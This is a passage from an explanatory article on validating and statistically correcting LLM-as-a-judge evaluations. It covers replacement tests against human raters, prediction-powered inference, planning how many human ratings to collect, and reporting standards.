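The test supports only the narrower conclusion that each judge was probably not much worse than one more graduate student at labelling examples like these. A share of 89% from 50 examples has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. With only three raters, a single comparison can also decide the outcome. If the first judge had beaten one student instead of two, it would have failed. The students' agreement with one another also matters, and Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report it, but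 the description of this test does not include it.

The test also measures how often a judge disagrees with the raters, but not which system benefits. Suppose a judge agrees with the raters on 94 of 100 comparisons and wrongly favours the researchers' own system in the other six. It could easily pass while raising that system's win rate by six points. That probably wouldn't change the conclusion for Avrahamy and colleagues, whose descriptions won two to three times as often as the alternatives, but it could change the winner in a study where one system beat another by 52% to 48%.

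### Testing a judge when the raters change

The original test requires the same raters to label every text, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test*, published in November 2026 by Omar, Dror and colleagues, removes this requirement. A program draws three human labels for each text and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the whole set. It then replaces one label per text with the model's and recalculates alpha. It repeats this on 300 random resamples of the data.

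The model passes if alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the raters' alpha) in at least 95% of the resamples. If the raters' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, and a tenth of that is 0.04, so the mixed group's alpha has to stay above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. In their standard setting, where the model reasons before it answers, 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings passed (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each pairing, 95 passed (47%). The larger figure is somewhat inflated, because trying several prompts on the same items gives a judge several chances to pass by luck. A team should choose its prompt on one set of items and run the test on another.

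Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed at labelling opinions in restaurant reviews, but none passed at rating persuasiveness. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets. The best open-weight judge, Gemma 3 12B, passed on 8 of 17. In 49 of the 71 passing cases, adding the model's label raised agreement, which suggests the model was a better choice than another rater from the same pool.

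On the one dataset of photographs with known answers, higher agreement went with greater accuracy, though it doesn't prove it. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, 8 passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. A test of about 100 items was often enough. In simulations of that size, 88% of models that were better than the raters passed, compared with fewer than 5% of those that were worse.

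Passing the test means less when the human raters hardly agree. If their alpha is 0.05, the margin is 0.095, so the mixed group could have an alpha of 0 and still pass. In the simulations, a model that labelled texts at random never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when it was lower. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Even then, a model can pass for the whole pool of raters and fail for a group within it. On a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four models passed with their best prompts. When the researchers ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

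Both tests show whether a model can replace one rater in a group of humans, but a paper that uses only a model judge replaces the whole group. The tests also cannot detect a mistake that the model shares with the raters.

### Correcting the judge with human ratings

If a team includes its human ratings in the result, the judge can be worse than a human rater, as long as the team knows how far off the judge's scores are on average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most teams instead treat a judge's verdicts as correct or use rules of thumb, such as combining the answers to several prompts, which cannot remove a bias that all the answers share.

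Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the judge's average over a large set of texts and subtracts its average error on a small set that people have also rated:

estimate = judge's average on the large set − (judge's average on the small set − human average on the small set)

Suppose a team wants to know how often people prefer system A to system B. The judge picks A in 55% of 5,000 comparisons. On 200 other pairs, people pick A 52% of the time and the judge picks it 56% of the time. The judge overestimates the preference for A by 4 points on these 200 pairs, so the corrected estimate is 55 − 4 = 51%.

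A refinement called PPI++ controls how much influence the judge has:

estimate = human average on the small set + *λ* × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the small set)

This formula is the same as the first when *λ* is 1 and leaves out the judge when *λ* is 0. With *λ* at 0.58, the estimate in the example is 52 + 0.58 × (55 − 56) ≈ 51.4%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the precision of these estimates when each comparison has a winner and a loser. Let *m* be the number of comparisons that people have labelled and *n* the number that only the judge has labelled. If each system truly wins half the time, and the judge agrees with people 80% of the time whichever system wins, the calculation for 200 human labels and 5,000 judge labels is:

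- Human labels alone: variance = 0.25/*m* = 0.25/200 = 0.00125, so the standard error is 3.5 percentage points.
- Judge at full weight (*λ* = 1): variance = 0.25/*n* + 0.20/*m* = 0.00005 + 0.00100 = 0.00105, so the standard error is 3.2 points.
- Judge at the best weight (*λ* = 0.58): variance = 0.00082, so the standard error is 2.9 points.

In the second line, 0.20 is the share of comparisons on which the judge and people disagree. These disagreements add noise to the correction, which is why a smaller weight works better. Without the judge, the team would need about 306 human labels to get a standard error of 2.9 points, so the judge has added the equivalent of 106 labels. The next table also shows what happens if the team skips the correction.

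| Method | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels | 3.5 | ± 6.9 | 200 |
| Corrected judge, full weight | 3.2 | ± 6.4 | 238 |
| Corrected judge, best weight | 2.9 | ± 5.6 | 306 |
| Uncorrected judge | 0.7 | ± 1.4 | None, if the judge is biased |

An uncorrected judge gives a much narrower interval than the other methods, but that interval can miss the true value. Suppose the two systems are equal, and the judge counts 25% of A's losses as wins and 15% of A's wins as losses. The judge agrees with people 80% of the time, yet the team will report that A wins about 55% of the time, with an interval of roughly 53.6% to 56.4%. The true figure of 50% is far outside that interval. Collecting more judge labels would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

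Correcting a judge once is not enough, because its bias can depend on which systems it compares. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, whichever system wins. If systems A and B each win half the time, its mistakes cancel out and it correctly estimates A's win rate at 50%. If A truly wins 70% of the time, the judge's estimate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%, which is 8 points too low. A team that checked the judge only on equal systems would miss this bias, so it needs human labels for the systems it is comparing now.

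Another correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medicine, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here it uses the judge's separate error rates on wins and losses, and it would correct the 62% to 70%. But Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that for large samples it is less precise than prediction-powered inference. With the 200 human and 5,000 judge labels above, its standard error would be about 4.9 points, larger than with the human labels alone.

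Correcting a judge for a suspected bias without checking against human ratings can also backfire. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for judges' preference for longer texts. It helped where length was unrelated to quality. But in SummEval, longer summaries tended to have higher human scores (a correlation of 0.79), and the correction made the judge worse at finding the best ones.

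For prediction-powered inference, the human-rated texts should be a random sample of the whole set. If people rate only texts that are difficult for the judge, the judge's error will probably be larger than usual, and the correction will be wrong unless the team weights the ratings to account for this. Most versions also require researchers to fix the sampling plan in advance, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer versions that let them choose the next comparison based on earlier results.

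The method also treats the human ratings as correct, so any errors in them carry over into the corrected results. Its interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of texts but not from the choice of raters. In Yao and colleagues' study, for example, a judge corrected with the original ratings would have reproduced the original raters' leniency.

### How many human ratings to plan

In most studies that check a judge, researchers stop using the human ratings once the judge has passed. Jane Paik Kim, in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that this wastes the ratings and that researchers rarely justify how many they collect. Agreement can also vary greatly within one study. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues on empathy in conversation, where the kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. Kim would plan the human ratings in advance,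 as medical researchers plan the size of a clinical trial.

The calculation starts with *n*\*, the number of texts people would have to rate if there were no judge. It also needs *R*², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's scores predict, which is the square of their correlation. If the judge scores *N* texts in total, Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give *n*, the number that people must rate:

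*n* = *N* / [1 + (*N*/*n*\* − 1) / (1 − *R*²)]

If a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge, adding 2,000 judge ratings with an *R*² of 0.70 reduces that number to 2,000 / (1 + 9/0.30) ≈ 65. But an *R*² of 0.70 means a correlation of 0.84, which is higher than most judges have reached in comparisons with human raters so far. GPT-4o's average correlation in Bavaresco and colleagues' tests was 0.50, which gives an *R*² of 0.25. With that judge, the study would need about 154 human ratings.

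Adding more judge ratings helps less and less, because *n* can never fall below *n*\* × (1 − *R*²). With an *R*² of 0.70, a study that would need 200 human ratings without a judge still needs at least 60. A weak judge brings almost no benefit, however many ratings it provides. In a study that would need 100 human ratings without a judge, doubling the judge ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed only from 95 to 92 when *R*² is 0.1, compared with from 33 to 25 when *R*² is 0.8.

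A team can save a little more by having people rate fewer of the texts that the judge handles well. Kim gives an example with 500 texts on which *R*² is 0.8 and 500 on which it is 0.3. The best plan has people rate 33 of the first group and 61 of the second, 94 in all. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. Rating 150 of the first group and 45 of the second would be no more precise than either plan. In Kim's comparisons, the best plans saved at most 12.9% over an equal sampling rate, and only about 2% when the judge was similarly good on both groups.

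These plans rely on an *R*² from a pilot study. If the pilot overestimates it, the main study will have too few human ratings. A small pilot could easily overestimate it, especially if the team tries several judges and keeps the one with the highest correlation.

The formula also shows that close comparisons require many human ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting that A wins 55% of the time, a team needs about 780 human comparisons without a judge, and at least 500 with a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time, as in the earlier example. In a typical academic study with about 100 items, then, adding a judge would make a weak comparison somewhat stronger but would not let the team use fewer raters.

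Whether the judge is worth adding depends on prices. In 2023, a judge's label cost about 1 cent and a person's about 25 cents, so 5,000 judge labels would have cost $50 and replaced 106 human labels costing about $27. At the $0.25 per 1,000 judgements that Lushtaku and colleagues reported in 2026, the same 5,000 labels would cost $1.25.

### Why the savings are limited

Judges help least in evaluating the newest and strongest systems, where researchers most want help. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

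For example, suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A judge that is no more accurate than the chatbot will misjudge at least 100 of the answers. Suppose it spots all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong, which only human labels can reveal. Its *R*² is 0.44, so even with unlimited judge labels, each human label is as informative as at most 1.8 human labels used alone. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, that limit falls to about 1.25. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the savings in human labels were even smaller than the theoretical limit.

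The limit does not apply when the judge is more accurate than the system, as can happen when a strong model judges a weak one. A judge with the correct answer in its prompt may also do much better than a system that has to find the answer. A company that uses a large model to evaluate many small, cheap ones could therefore save more than half of its human labels, but the limit would still apply to a laboratory testing a model that is better than any available judge.

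### What to report

Readers can't make much use of a replacement test or a correction unless they can see how the researchers carried it out. For the replacement test, Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe the raters' expertise, training and instructions, explain the choice of margin, and report how closely the raters agreed. They should also say which judges they compared and how each performed. These details matter because a team could make a judge look good by comparing it with poor raters. Publishing the individual human ratings would let others repeat the test with a stricter margin.

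The 45 questions in LLJ Cards, by Chehbouni and colleagues, fall into five groups: the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final procedure, and the evaluation of the judge itself. The most unusual are those about the trial phase, which cover which models and prompts the team tried, whether the test set contained hard cases, whether the criteria changed along the way, and why the team stopped adjusting the judge. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a high agreement figure came from one attempt or from the best of 50. Other questions cover the model's version, the date of access, the full prompt, and whether the team offers an open-weight alternative to a closed judge.

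*ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, ACL 2026) proposes a shorter standard for systems that work in several steps, such as retrieving documents and then writing an answer. Its audit of 55 papers on such systems from 2022 to 2025 found that 75% lacked controls on randomness and 61% lacked records of the intermediate steps. The standard lists the minimum that another team would need to repeat an evaluation, including the prompts, the judge's settings and a copy of the retrieved documents.

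Both standards are voluntary, and a long form is easy to fill in badly. The NLP conferences' checklist for human annotation had little visible effect on reporting. Reviewers could probably achieve more by insisting on a few things that directly affect the conclusion, including a pinned version of the judge, its exact prompt, the number of human ratings, how the team chose the texts for them, and an interval for each result that allows for the judge's errors. A reviewer who sees an interval of ±1.4 points from 5,000 uncorrected judge labels would know to ask about bias.

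For work in languages other than English, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* adds that researchers should check the judge in every language they report on. They should also say which speakers the human raters represent and keep an older metric alongside the judge where reference texts exist. Even a crude metric that compares character strings can show that a system has answered in the wrong dialect, which a judge might overlook.

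### Human ratings for different uses

The human ratings a study needs depend on the conclusion it is meant to support. A comparison of two summarisers on factual accuracy can use a model judge for most of the scoring if human raters agree closely and the judge has passed a test on similar summaries. A claim that readers enjoy one system's stories more requires ratings from readers, because correcting the judge against paid raters would only make its scores match theirs.

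With harmful text, a team can give human raters only a small sample where the judge is reliable, but the sample must include texts the judge labeled harmless, or nobody will find the harmful ones it missed. The raters must also consent to the work and receive the support it requires.

In low-resource languages, it is hard to find raters at all. If no fluent speakers are available, a team cannot estimate the judge's error, and no statistical method can make up for their absence.

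The table applies these points to six common uses. The numbers are starting points, because the right sample size depends on how close the systems are and how well the judge predicts human ratings.

| Use | What the judge can do | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checks during development | Score every new version | None for routine changes. A small sample when the judge, the prompt or the kind of text changes, and a human evaluation before publication or release. |
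| Published ranking of systems | Score all the outputs, with a correction | A random sample of output from every system in the ranking. About 100 texts with three raters each to test the judge, and several hundred comparisons to separate close systems. |
| Claims about users | Help choose which versions to try with users | Responses or behaviour from the users themselves. Paid raters only if they resemble those users. |
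| Subjective criteria, such as humour or enjoyment | Predict the average response | Several ratings of each text from every group the claim covers, with the spread reported as well as the average. A separate test of the judge for each group. |
| Harmful text | Sort most of the material | A random sample that includes texts the judge considers harmless, with extra ratings where it is least reliable. |
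| Low-resource languages | Add to human ratings, not replace them | Ratings by fluent speakers in each language and, where it matters, each dialect. Results from English do not count as a check. |
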